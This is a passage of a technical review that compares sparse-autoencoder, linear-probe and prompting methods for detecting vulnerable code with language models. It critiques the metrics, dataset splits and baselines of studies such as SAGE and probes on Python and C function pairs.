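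L_class is the error of a linear classifier that predicts the label from z. If the classifier gives the correct label probability p, the error is −ω log p, with a larger weight ω for the rarer class. PreciseBugs has four safe training samples for every vulnerable one, so ω is 1.6 for vulnerable samples and 0.4 for safe ones. The BigVul and PrimeVul training sets are balanced, so ω is 1 for both classes. The weight γ of L_class is 1.0.

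The main difference from an ordinary SAE is that the gradient of L_class also changes the encoder. A latent for missing length checks improves reconstruction on only a few functions. Training with labels gives the encoder another reason to learn it, because it reduces the classification error wherever a missing check predicts the label. A latent for long functions or for one project's naming habits also reduces that error wherever it predicts the label.

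The dictionary has 16 times as many latents as h has dimensions, or 65,536 for CodeLlama-7B, and the encoder and decoder together have about 540 million weights. Each function contributes only one training vector, so there are 16,296 vectors from BigVul and 9,157 from PrimeVul, both fewer than the number of latents. General-purpose SAEs learn from millions or billions of tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that 5 million were too few for stable latents. Shan and colleagues also train a new SAE for every combination of dataset and language model, so each SAE is closer to a description of one labeled dataset than to a general dictionary of the model's concepts.

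### BigVul, PrimeVul and PreciseBugs

Shan and colleagues removed training functions from BigVul and PrimeVul if they were at least 75% similar to a test function. This makes memorization less useful but leaves BigVul's many wrong labels in place.

| Dataset | Training samples | Vulnerable : safe | Test samples | Vulnerable : safe | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 16,296 | 1 : 1 | 18,864 | 1 : 17 | 471 tokens |
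| PrimeVul | 9,157 | 1 : 1 | 24,788 | 1 : 44 | 693 tokens |
| PreciseBugs | 19,161 | 1 : 4 | 2,775 | 1 : 4 | 13,660 tokens |

Ye, Chen and Le Goues (2023) introduced PreciseBugs in *PreciseBugCollector*. They linked GitHub commits to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs. This gave them 12,602 real bugs, each with its type, fix and exact location. They generated another million by altering correct code, for example by changing an operator or deleting a block, and keeping the changes that made a test fail.

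Shan and colleagues took whole files, not functions, from PreciseBugs. They trained on files from before January 2023, tested on later ones, and call the result a zero-day benchmark. But Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder came out in 2024, so their training data may include some of the test files.

### Fine-tuning, probe and SAE on the same model

The table gives the published MCC for each detector with CodeLlama-7B. The last three rows are versions of SAGE that differ only in pooling.

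| Detector | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Linear probe | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Unsupervised SAE | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SAGE, max pooling | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| SAGE, mean pooling | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| SAGE, last token | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

SAGE scored similarly with the other three language models, at 0.72 to 0.77 on BigVul and 0.21 to 0.22 on PrimeVul. The unsupervised SAE also beat the linear probe on all three datasets, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for latents on ordinary text.

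The MCC of 0.24 on PrimeVul seems to be a mistake, because the precision (17.9%) and recall (32.4%) in the same row imply 0.22, about the same as with mean pooling. Shan and colleagues write that mean pooling dilutes the signal, which fits the BigVul results but not the PrimeVul results.

Shan and colleagues' fine-tuned model is also a weak baseline. Its F1 was 19% on BigVul and 9% on PrimeVul, whereas the five models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned scored 63 to 68% on BigVul and 18 to 21% on PrimeVul. One likely reason is that Shan and colleagues trained on balanced data, which tends to make a classifier flag too many functions, while Ding and colleagues kept the natural mix of mostly safe functions. Shan and colleagues also limited the fine-tuned model to 512 tokens of each sample.

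SAGE's F1 with CodeLlama-7B was 80% on BigVul and 23% on PrimeVul. Simple classifiers in earlier studies came close to these scores or exceeded them. A word-count classifier had an F1 of 86% on BigVul in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, and a classifier using 23 code metrics had an F1 of 20% on PrimeVul in a study by Weissberg and colleagues. These comparisons are rough because each team prepared its data differently. A word-count classifier trained on SAGE's data would be a useful baseline.

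### Two thresholds on PrimeVul

On BigVul, SAGE is better than the probe. It flagged 821 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions with 180 false alarms, while the probe flagged 811 with about 2,400. No threshold would let the probe match SAGE, because one strict enough to cut its false alarms to 180 would also lower its recall.

On PrimeVul, the probe has a higher balanced accuracy than SAGE (72.7% versus 64.5%), but SAGE has a higher MCC. The rates below follow from the published precision and recall, and the last column is an estimate.

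| Detector, PrimeVul | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 85% | over 40% | 69.5% | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Linear probe | 70% | 24.4% | 72.7% | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Unsupervised SAE | 29% | 4.0% | 62.7% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| SAGE, mean pooling | 47% | 6.8% | 69.9% | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| SAGE, last token | 32% | 3.4% | 64.5% | 0.22 | 0.83 |

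The probe flags a quarter of all functions and SAGE flags 4%. Balanced accuracy weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate equally. In this test set, one point of recall is five or six vulnerabilities, while one point of false positive rate is 242 false alarms. MCC is more sensitive to the false alarms, so it favours SAGE, the stricter detector.

Shan and colleagues prefer MCC because the classes are imbalanced, and they describe the baselines' high recall as a failure to discriminate. But much of the difference may come from the thresholds alone. A probe trained on balanced data gives scores suited to data in which half the functions are vulnerable. Raising its threshold would reduce false alarms without retraining.

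AUROC would show which detector ranks functions better, but they don't report it. A rough estimate is possible if each detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes:

AUROC ≈ Φ((q(recall) − q(false positive rate)) / √2),

where q is the inverse of Φ. By this estimate, the fine-tuned model, the probe and the unsupervised SAE rank functions equally well, and their different MCC scores are only a matter of threshold. SAGE ranks slightly better. At SAGE's false positive rate of 3.4%, the probe would catch about 27% of vulnerabilities instead of SAGE's 32%, and its MCC would rise from 0.15 to 0.18.

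The estimate could easily be off by more than the gap between 0.80 and 0.83. The assumption about the distribution is doubtful for SAGE in particular, since many functions may activate none of the relevant latents and have nearly the same score. Publishing each function's score would settle the question.

### Windows centred on the bug

PreciseBugs files are often too long for the language models. Shan and colleagues therefore cut a window of 4,096 tokens from each long file, centred on the annotated bug or, in a repaired file, on the fix. Someone scanning new code wouldn't know where to put the window, so they would have to test several per file, and each could raise a false alarm.

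The centring may also have invalidated the test of the fine-tuned model. If the model's input was limited to the first 512 tokens of each window, it left out the bug, which was about 2,000 tokens in, and the MCC of −0.02 would not be evidence about fine-tuning.

Even with this help, SAGE performed poorly. With CodeLlama-7B, it flagged about 60% of the files, and 23.5% of its alarms were correct, compared with 21% if it had flagged every file. Its published MCC ranges from 0.10 to 0.12 across the four models, but for three of them the precision and recall imply an MCC about 0.03 lower. The paper's headline gain of 318% on unseen data compares SAGE's MCC of 0.118 with 0.028 for a prompted Claude Opus 4.5.

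Shan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the language models' lack of knowledge about new kinds of attack. The length of the samples may also contribute, because SAGE reads only the last token of the window, so the model has to carry any information about the bug forward over about 2,000 tokens of unrelated code.

The comparison with the probe is also uncertain on this dataset, because the probe and SAGE were probably tested on different sets of files. The probe's figures are consistent with a test set in which 17% of files are vulnerable, and SAGE's with one in which 21% are.

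SAGE's MCC was positive for most programming languages, while many other detectors had negative scores. PHP has 946 test files and C and C++ together have 315, but Rust has twelve, Kotlin and Swift have six each, and Objective-C has none. Shan and colleagues highlight Gemini 3 Pro's MCC of −0.50 on Kotlin, where only one test file is vulnerable. They warn against reading much into the smallest sets but still conclude that SAGE learns universal features of defects, which is hard to reconcile with its overall MCC of about 0.1.

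### A dense network of the same width

SAGE's encoder and classifier are together a neural network with one very wide hidden layer, whereas the linear probe has no hidden layer. SAGE could therefore outperform the probe because it can learn nonlinear patterns, with sparsity perhaps contributing little. Shan and colleagues didn't test this against a dense network with the same 65,536 hidden units, trained on the same labels but without the sparsity and reconstruction terms.

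They found that larger dictionaries, up to 16 times the width of the activations, gave steadily better results on BigVul. They take this as evidence that more dimensions help separate mixed concepts, but a dense network might also improve with width.

The unsupervised SAE partly controls for the effect of labels, because its encoder learns without them. It still raised MCC on BigVul from the probe's 0.39 to 0.63, and labels can't explain that part of the gain. The gain might not require a well-trained SAE either. A wide layer of random weights can help a linear classifier separate classes that overlap in the original activations, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights worked nearly as well as normal ones for probing.

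Shan and colleagues train a separate SAE at each layer and use the one where vulnerable and safe code are easiest to separate. They list training and test sets but no validation set, so they may have chosen the layer by its test results, which would inflate SAGE's scores. On BigVul, the inflation would be small compared with SAGE's lead. On PreciseBugs, the MCC of a detector that guesses at random varies by about 0.02 from chance alone, and the best of 32 such detectors would typically reach 0.04, a sizable part of SAGE's score there.

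The paper also doesn't specify which layer the linear probe reads. If it reads the final layer, the paper's diagnosis implies that the probe had a weaker signal than SAGE. A fair test would give the probe its best layer too, chosen on validation data.

### Training cost

Training SAGE on a 7-billion-parameter model took about a fifth as long as fine-tuning. ReVD, a detector trained on preferences between correct and incorrect reasoning, took 27 times as long to train as SAGE. SAGE trains quickly because the language model stays frozen and processes each training sample only once. The SAE then learns from the stored activations.

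SAGE trains more parameters than fine-tuning methods that update only small adapters, although Shan and colleagues recommend it to practitioners as a lightweight module with very few trainable parameters. VulLLM, one of those adapter methods, trains 168 million. A logistic regression on one layer of CodeLlama-7B trains about 4,100 and can use the same stored activations. SAGE may still need little compute to run. If the signal really peaks by layer 8, a scanner could stop there and skip the remaining three quarters of the language model.

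### About 220 latents without names

To find out how many latents SAGE needs, Shan and colleagues selected those active on vulnerable samples but not on safe ones, ranked them by average strength, and kept the top K. About 220 latents, less than 1% of the dictionary, were enough to reach 95% of the best performance. They infer that information about vulnerabilities is concentrated in a few features.

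But they name none of these latents and show no code that activates one. They leave translating the latents into explanations to future work. Without names, a reviewer who sees that latent 40,212 is active learns only that SAGE classifies the code as vulnerable, which the score already shows.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values match the presence or absence of a single concept. Training with labels can produce latents that don't meet this definition. The classification term favours any latent that is active on only one class, whether it responds to missing length checks or to a mixture of unrelated coding habits that happen to correlate with BigVul's labels. The small number of useful latents may therefore reflect the training method rather than the language model.

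Label-guided latents can still be readable. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, trained SAEs together with a classifier on news articles, film reviews and tweets. The classifier predicts the label the language model assigns, not the true label, so the latents help explain the model's decisions. On news articles, they found latents for technology companies and for cybersecurity and spam.

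They also measured readability as the average similarity between texts that activate the same latent. With Llama 8B, the standardized score was 0.37 for their method and 0.07 for an ordinary SAE. The improvement came mainly from a penalty on latents that are active on more than 10% of texts, while the classifier mostly increased the latents' influence on the model's predictions. SAGE has a classifier but no limit on how often a single latent may be active.

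Labels may also make the dictionary describe the activations less accurately. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images from 1,000 categories. Its SAE learns which categories each latent belongs to while it learns to reconstruct the activations. It explained 93.4% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for a similar SAE without labels. With randomly shuffled labels, it explained 97.7%, so the loss came from the labels' content rather than the added training components.

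The shuffled labels also helped check whether the latents represented their assigned categories. The average cosine similarity between a latent's assigned categories and its behaviour on new images was 0.82 with true labels and 0.02 with shuffled ones. An ordinary SAE with a penalty on latent size, trained without labels, did surprisingly well. Once Stępień and colleagues had matched its latents to categories, it classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 75 to 80% for their label-guided versions.

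The same control would be easy to run on SAGE by training an SAE on shuffled vulnerability labels. If that SAE also produced a few hundred latents active only on training samples labeled vulnerable, SAGE's 220 latents would be weak evidence of a compact set of security concepts. Reading the functions that most strongly activate each of the 220 would be a more direct test.

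## Linear probes on Python code and unseen weakness types

Shan and colleagues did not test SAGE on types of weakness missing from its training data, although reviewers of new code will encounter them. In August 2026, Wiryadi, an independent researcher, trained linear probes on four types of weakness in Python and tested them on other types. On 147 real vulnerabilities, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fixed version 61 to 67% of the time. Prompting the same models to assess the code gave lower rates, but the difference between the probes and the best kind of prompt was usually not significant.

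The most popular coding agents run on models with private weights, so customers can't read the activations. Wiryadi suggests that a customer could instead have an open model review the agent's code and attach a probe to that model. He has not yet tried this on code that agents wrote.

### Four types for training, others for testing

The training data comes from SVEN, Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev's 2023 dataset of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Wiryadi used the four CWEs with enough Python code: path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder; command injection (CWE-78); cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where an attacker plants a script in a web page; and SQL injection (CWE-89). In all four, untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation.

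The test data comes from PatchEval, a 2025 benchmark of how well language models can repair real CVEs. Of its Python CVEs, 234 have none of the four CWE labels, and developers fixed 147 of those by changing a single function. "Unseen" means only that the labels differ. A CVE labeled CWE-77, the general category of command injection, would count as unseen even though CWE-78 is a special case of it.

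For each of five open models, Wiryadi tried many combinations of layer, pooling and regularization strength and kept the one with the best AUROC in cross-validation. He put all functions from a project on the same side of every split. Developers often repeat a mistake within a project, so one commit may repair ten functions that build SQL queries by joining strings, all in the same way. A random split would put some of these functions in the training set and some in the test set, and a probe could score well by recognizing the project's own database helper. Lbath and Amini measured a similar effect on C code, where keeping projects apart lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The splits they compared against already kept each commit together, so a fully random split might have inflated accuracy by more.

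The table gives the results on 152 held-out SVEN functions and on PatchEval. The last three columns are within-pair ranking accuracy.

| Model | AUROC, SVEN | Accuracy, SVEN | Seen types, 169 CVEs | Unseen types, 234 CVEs | Unseen, one function changed, 147 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 76% | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 74% | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
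| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 77% | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 74% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 72% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

On SVEN, the probes also work with an absolute threshold of 0.5, classifying about three quarters of the functions correctly. The same models' written answers are right 49 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. With only 152 functions, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the differences between models mean little.

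On the 147 unseen CVEs, all five models rank significantly more than half of the pairs correctly. The five results are not independent, because any quirk of these CVEs would affect every model. Still, the signal does not seem to depend much on the type of weakness. Ranking accuracy is about ten points higher on seen types than on unseen ones for the two Qwen models, but the difference is at most three points for the other three.

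### The same models, prompted three ways

Wiryadi also asked each model whether a function contains a vulnerability. One prompt had no examples, one had a few worked examples of other weakness types (few-shot prompting), and one asked the model to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). He then compared the probability of "yes" relative to "no" between the two versions of each function, using the logits (the scores a model assigns to every possible next token).

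| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek | Devstral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Few-shot prompt | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

The probe has the higher rate in all fifteen comparisons. Wiryadi tested each difference with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that one method ranks correctly and the other doesn't. The probe's lead is significant for three models against the prompt without examples (Qwen 7B, DeepSeek and Devstral), for four against few-shot prompting (all except Qwen 14B), and for one against chain-of-thought prompting (DeepSeek). The test set is too small to confirm anything but large differences, and even the probe's 17-point lead over the prompt without examples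 on Qwen 14B is not significant.

The probe's lead is less certain because Wiryadi treats ties inconsistently. He leaves out pairs on which the probe's two scores are exactly equal, but counts ties in the prompted answers as errors. The published confidence intervals fit 133 to 143 pairs per model, so he probably left out 4 to 14 ties for each. Counting the probe's ties as errors too would lower its rates to about 58 to 62%, and Qwen 7B's probe would then only equal chain-of-thought prompting.

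Second, the probe learned from labeled examples which direction means "vulnerable", while no labels were used to interpret the prompted probabilities. DeepSeek's rate of 33.6% is far below chance. Reversing its rankings would make about 66% of them correct, more than its probe achieves. The rate may be so low because fixed functions contain visible security code, such as a call that escapes user input, which makes the model more inclined to answer "yes". DeepSeek also gave no verdict 16% of the time with this prompt, so its rate comes from fewer pairs. A fairer comparison would use the SVEN labels to decide which way to read each model's probabilities.

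### Why written verdicts tie

The models' written verdicts are much less useful than the probabilities behind them. A model writes the same verdict for both functions in 72 to 97% of pairs, but its probabilities tie in at most 1%. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.93 on the vulnerable function and 0.88 on the fixed one will normally write "yes" for both.

The prompt without examples produces ties on 90–97% of pairs, and chain-of-thought prompting still produces them on 72–86%. Across all prompts and models, the written verdict is "yes" for the vulnerable function and "no" for the fixed one in only 1–13% of pairs.

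The probe's ranking accuracy can't be fairly compared with the 1 to 13% for written verdicts, which have to be right about both functions separately. A fair comparison would use the probe's pair-correct rate, which Wiryadi does not report for PatchEval. He also gives no AUROC or false positive rate there, so the results don't show how many false alarms the probe would raise on unfamiliar weakness types. He says the main step remaining before deployment is to turn the ranking signal into a detector with an absolute threshold.

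### Patches that add code

The probes might also be responding to length, since patched functions are usually longer. Wiryadi does not compare the probes with function length. In a C study, always choosing the shorter function as the vulnerable one was right for 87.5% of the pairs, and the same rule might well beat the probes' 67% here.

This is more of a concern because all five of his probes use max pooling or its sliding-window variant. Longer functions tend to have larger pooled values, since each extra token gives every dimension another chance to reach a high value. A probe trained on SVEN could learn that fixed functions contain additional checks, which would also help it with other weakness types. Testing the probes on pairs in which the fix removed code would show how much of their success depends on those added checks.

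Wiryadi's experiment therefore suggests that the activations contain a signal that helps rank a vulnerable function above its fix, and that this signal carries over to other weakness types in Python. Ranking 64% of pairs correctly is a small effect. If the score differences between versions are normally distributed, their mean is only about a third of their standard deviation. His early tests on weakness types found mostly in C and C++ did no better than chance. Melo and colleagues later ranked 87 to 88% of C pairs correctly, but their AUROC was at most 0.65.

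### A separate probe for each weakness type

A year earlier, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) had used SVEN to compare probes with prompting in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*. The probes were a first step towards their main aim of making models write safer code. They trained a separate probe for each of SVEN's nine CWEs, four mostly in Python and five mostly in C, using about 50 to 150 functions per probe. Each probe takes the last token's activations as input. The table gives the average accuracy for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on balanced test sets.

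| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with examples | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, code only | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, with examples | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Small neural network, with examples | 72% | 77% | 80% |

The prompt described the weakness and gave two vulnerable and two secure examples. Putting examples before the code raised the linear probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points, although the models' own answers remained poor. The examples may help the model represent the difference between vulnerable and secure code. A small neural network did no better overall than the linear probe, so there is little sign that the linear probe missed a strong nonlinear signal.

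Prompting performed less poorly than the averages suggest. The 14B model's 40% is below chance mainly because 27% of its answers were unusable. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which Yu and colleagues tested only with prompts, recognized 99% of the SQL injections and judged 68% of the repaired versions safe. But it flagged at most 2% of the vulnerable functions for each of the five C weakness types, so its average was close to chance.

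The benefit of a larger model was also uneven. For the linear probe with examples, the results for single CWEs give these averages:

| Weakness types | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types, mostly Python | 68% | 88% | 93% |
| Five types, mostly C | 70% | 72% | 74% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on Python. The hardest types for the 14B model were out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and null pointer dereferences (CWE-476), each with 60% accuracy. Both often result from a missing check, whereas a Python SQL injection is often visible where the code joins user input to a query. The paper also has results from probes on activations reduced to fewer dimensions. It labels the two sets of results inconsistently, but both sets have the same pattern, including 60% accuracy on the two hardest types.

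Every accuracy for a single CWE is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only ten test functions per type and 90 in total. The 95% confidence interval for the 14B model's 82% would then run from about 73% to 89%, and the 60% on one type would mean six correct answers out of ten. Yu and colleagues sampled the training and test functions at random and don't mention keeping pairs or projects in the same split. Their higher 82% is therefore weaker evidence than Wiryadi's 72 to 77%.

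Separate probes would also produce more false alarms, because a reviewer seldom knows in advance which weakness to look for and would have to run all nine on every function. If each probe independently flagged 20% of safe functions, 87% of safe functions would trigger at least one false alarm. Wiryadi avoids this by using a single probe per model.

Lbath and Amini cite this work and A. Khatri's *Probing the Prefill* (August 2026) as evidence that linear probes can partly separate secure from insecure code on toy datasets.

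### Probes that predict complexity

*LPASS* uses linear probes to predict how complex a function is, and fine-tuned models to classify vulnerabilities. Wiryadi incorrectly describes it as an earlier use of linear probes to classify vulnerabilities in C and C++. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues developed the method to find out how many layers they could remove from a model before fine-tuning it. They trained a probe, which is a small classifier, on each layer to predict two measures: cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, and Halstead difficulty, which depends on the variety of its operators and operands. They then cut the model at the layer where these predictions stopped improving.

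This meant removing 13 of the 18 layers in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the shortened model's accuracy at naming the weakness type was within three points of the full model's. Removing layers at random lowered accuracy by at least 20%. Training the probes took under two and a half minutes, while fine-tuning the model took nearly an hour and a half on average.

The vulnerability scores themselves are doubtful. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues sort 162,887 functions from PrimeVul into ten weakness types, but PrimeVul has only 6,968 vulnerable functions. Most of the sorted functions must therefore be safe ones that carry the CWE label of a commit or CVE, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to recognize which project or commit a function came from. The full Gemma model separated vulnerable from safe code with an F1 of 95.9% on DiverseVul and 95.3% on BigVul. Both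 tests had ten samples labeled vulnerable for every safe one, so flagging every sample would have given an F1 of 95.2%.

If the first five layers are enough to predict complexity, then a vulnerability probe on almost any layer can use complexity too. Adding an `if` statement raises a function's cyclomatic complexity by one, so this information could help a probe predict which version is fixed.

### Sparse latents on Python

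No published study appears to have tested SAE latents specifically on Python vulnerabilities. Shan and colleagues included Python in their PreciseBugs experiment, but as one of many languages.

The closest work is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025), which looked for latents that predict whether a program will work. Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma 2 2B short Python exercises and ran each program it wrote against three tests. They recorded the latents on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and chose the latent whose average activity differed most reliably between prompts that led to failing programs and prompts that led to working ones.

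The best latent for predicting failure had an AUROC of only about 0.6. It promoted words such as "None" but also unrelated foreign-language tokens, so its meaning is unclear. Tahimic and Cheng call its error detection reliable because its F1 was 0.821, and they suggest using it as an alarm. However, flagging every program would also give an F1 of 0.82, because the paper's percentages imply that about 70% of the programs failed.

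## Telling a C function from its own fix

Wiryadi's probes ranked 61 to 67% of Python pairs correctly. Two studies from autumn 2026 report higher rates on C code but explain them differently. In September, Maciej Cichoń and Bartłomiej Dmitruk published *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Their probes ranked 76 to 83% of pairs correctly, but a rule that picks the shorter version did better than every probe. They concluded that the probes depend on code that patches add. In October, Melo and colleagues described a direction in the activations that ranks 87 to 88% of pairs correctly, and concluded that language models represent which of two versions is riskier.

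### Weakness types and vulnerability status

Melo and colleagues ran eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of paired C functions. DeltaSecommits has 1,618 pairs from real security fixes, SVEN has 423 and PreciseBugs has 4,101. The researchers averaged each function's activations over all tokens, reduced the result to the 50 directions of greatest variance, and trained logistic regressions for two tasks.

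One task used only vulnerable functions and tested whether the probe could distinguish one CWE from another, such as an out-of-bounds write from an SQL injection. The median AUROC across all pairs of CWEs was 0.877. Related memory errors were the hardest to separate, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72 in one model. The other task tested whether the probe could distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.648. A small neural network did no better, so the low AUROC is probably not due to the probe's simplicity.

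Melo and colleagues take the gap of 0.23 as evidence that the models represent what code does much more clearly than whether it is safe. But a probe can tell CWEs apart by topic, since functions with an SQL injection build database queries and functions with an out-of-bounds write usually copy memory. A fix leaves the topic unchanged, so a gap between the two tasks is likely. Running the CWE probe on the fixed functions would show how much it relies on topic, because a probe that responds to the flaw itself should fail on them.

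Fine-tuned models can make the same mistake. *The Semantic Trap* (2026) describes models that score well on standard benchmarks by associating certain kinds of functionality with vulnerability, without detecting the cause of the flaw. The low AUROC is also hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' claim that language models have "precise" internal representations of the difference between vulnerable and secure code. Their own probes reached only 70 to 74% accuracy on weakness types found mostly in C.

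### One direction for all pairs

For the ranking result, Melo and colleagues used a simpler method than logistic regression. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation of the fixed functions in the training data, s̄, from that of the vulnerable ones, v̄. Shan and colleagues obtained their vulnerability direction for SAGE in the same way, but Melo and colleagues also scale it to length 1:

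d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

For a new pair with activations vᵢ and sᵢ, the direction ranks the versions correctly if

(vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0.

On DeltaSecommits, d computed from training pairs correctly ranked 87 to 88% of held-out pairs from layer 3 to layer 23, and 70% at layer 27. On SVEN, accuracy peaked at 86 to 87%. Accuracy hardly depended on model size, averaging about 86% both for three models with 7 billion parameters and for three with 13 to 15 billion.

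A direction computed from one family of weaknesses also worked on others. For example, a direction from memory errors correctly ranked 84% of the information disclosures and 80% of the resource leaks. The average across all such transfers was 84%, but the figure for injection flaws was only 70 to 75%.

A direction can rank pairs well and still be a poor detector. The table illustrates this with an invented example, giving each version's position along d.

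| Pair | Vulnerable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| C | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The vulnerable version has the higher value in all four pairs, so ranking accuracy is 100%. But no threshold classifies more than five of the eight functions correctly. A threshold of 7.4, for instance, flags both versions of A, only the vulnerable version of B, and neither version of C or D. The vulnerable function has the higher value in ten of the 16 combinations of one vulnerable and one fixed function, so AUROC is 0.625. With more pairs spread out in the same way, AUROC would approach 0.5.

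The published figures imply a similar pattern. If the scores and the differences within pairs are normally distributed, a ranking accuracy of 87.5% means that the average difference between a vulnerable function and its fix is 1.15 times the standard deviation of those differences. An AUROC of 0.648 means that the same average difference is only about half the standard deviation of scores among functions of one class. Most of the variation in scores therefore comes from differences between functions, and a fix changes a function's score only slightly by comparison.

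Melo and colleagues write that classifying a single function along this direction is near chance, because a detector normally has no fixed version to compare it with. They therefore don't present 87% as a detection score. They recommend using the direction in code review, where each proposed change comes with the code before and after the edit.

### Pairs divided between training and test data

Both studies kept the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function on the same side of every split. Separating them can lower a score to below chance, because a classifier that has memorized one version will give the other the wrong label.

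*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) describes a similar effect in brain imaging. If an experiment balances a variable across the whole dataset and researchers ignore that balance when splitting the data for cross-validation, accuracy can fall systematically below chance.

The pooling results of Melo and colleagues support the reading that keeping pairs together raised their last-token AUROC by 0.055. Averaging over tokens scored 0.117 higher than using the last token, whose AUROC must therefore have been about 0.53. If keeping pairs together did raise the score, an ordinary split would have given about 0.48, slightly below chance, as expected if the classifier memorized training functions. If separating pairs inflated the score instead, the ordinary split would have given about 0.59, but it is not obvious how a near-copy with the opposite label could help a classifier.

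Like Wiryadi, Cichoń and Dmitruk did not split any project between training and test data. Melo and colleagues mention no such rule, so their direction may have scored higher because similar repairs from the same project appeared in both sets.

### A detector that flags at a fixed rate

Most of Cichoń and Dmitruk's paper is about language models that give written verdicts. They pooled 5,705 pairs from PrimeVul, from ARVO (a collection of vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found) and from other CVE fixes. Sixty-eight models judged 1,000 of these pairs, one function at a time, and seven of the models also judged five existing benchmarks. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

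To interpret the results, they imagine a detector that flags every function with the same probability p, without looking at it. It flags the vulnerable version with probability p and clears the fixed one with probability 1 − p. The two decisions are independent, so the probability of getting the pair right is

pair-correct = p(1 − p).

The detector reverses the pair, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one, with the same probability, (1 − p)p. It flags both versions with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². The last column of the table gives its F1 on balanced data.

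| p | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

This detector has the same pair-correct rate at flag rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but its F1 is almost four times as high at 0.9. Its correct share minus its reversed share is always zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this difference the net score and use it to measure how much a model responds to the fix.

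Real models with higher F1 also tended to flag both versions of more pairs. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between F1 and the share of pairs with both versions flagged was 0.86. The correlation between F1 and the pair-correct rate was only 0.16, with a confidence interval that includes zero. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of six benchmarks, but it labeled only 8 to 12% of the pairs in those five correctly.

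For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was not significantly different from zero. But 64 of the 68 gave both versions the same verdict significantly more often than independent decisions would, so they were not flagging at random. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of functions and flagged both versions in 53% of pairs, compared with the 40% expected from independent decisions. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines most verdicts.

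Qwen3-8B, a small open model, labeled more pairs correctly than Claude Opus 4.8 (20.7% versus 17.7%), but it also reversed more (11.2% versus 1.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 therefore has the higher net score, 0.158 versus 0.095. The highest net score of any model was 0.22.

One published result is far outside this range. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 labeled both versions correctly in 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs. That implies an accuracy of at least 90.8% on the individual functions, but the best accuracy in *TREAT*'s test on single PrimeVul functions was 69.5%, by another model. The two tests may therefore have differed in more than their functions. For example, the model may have seen both versions together in the pair test, and comparing them is much easier than judging each one alone.

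### Probes against function length

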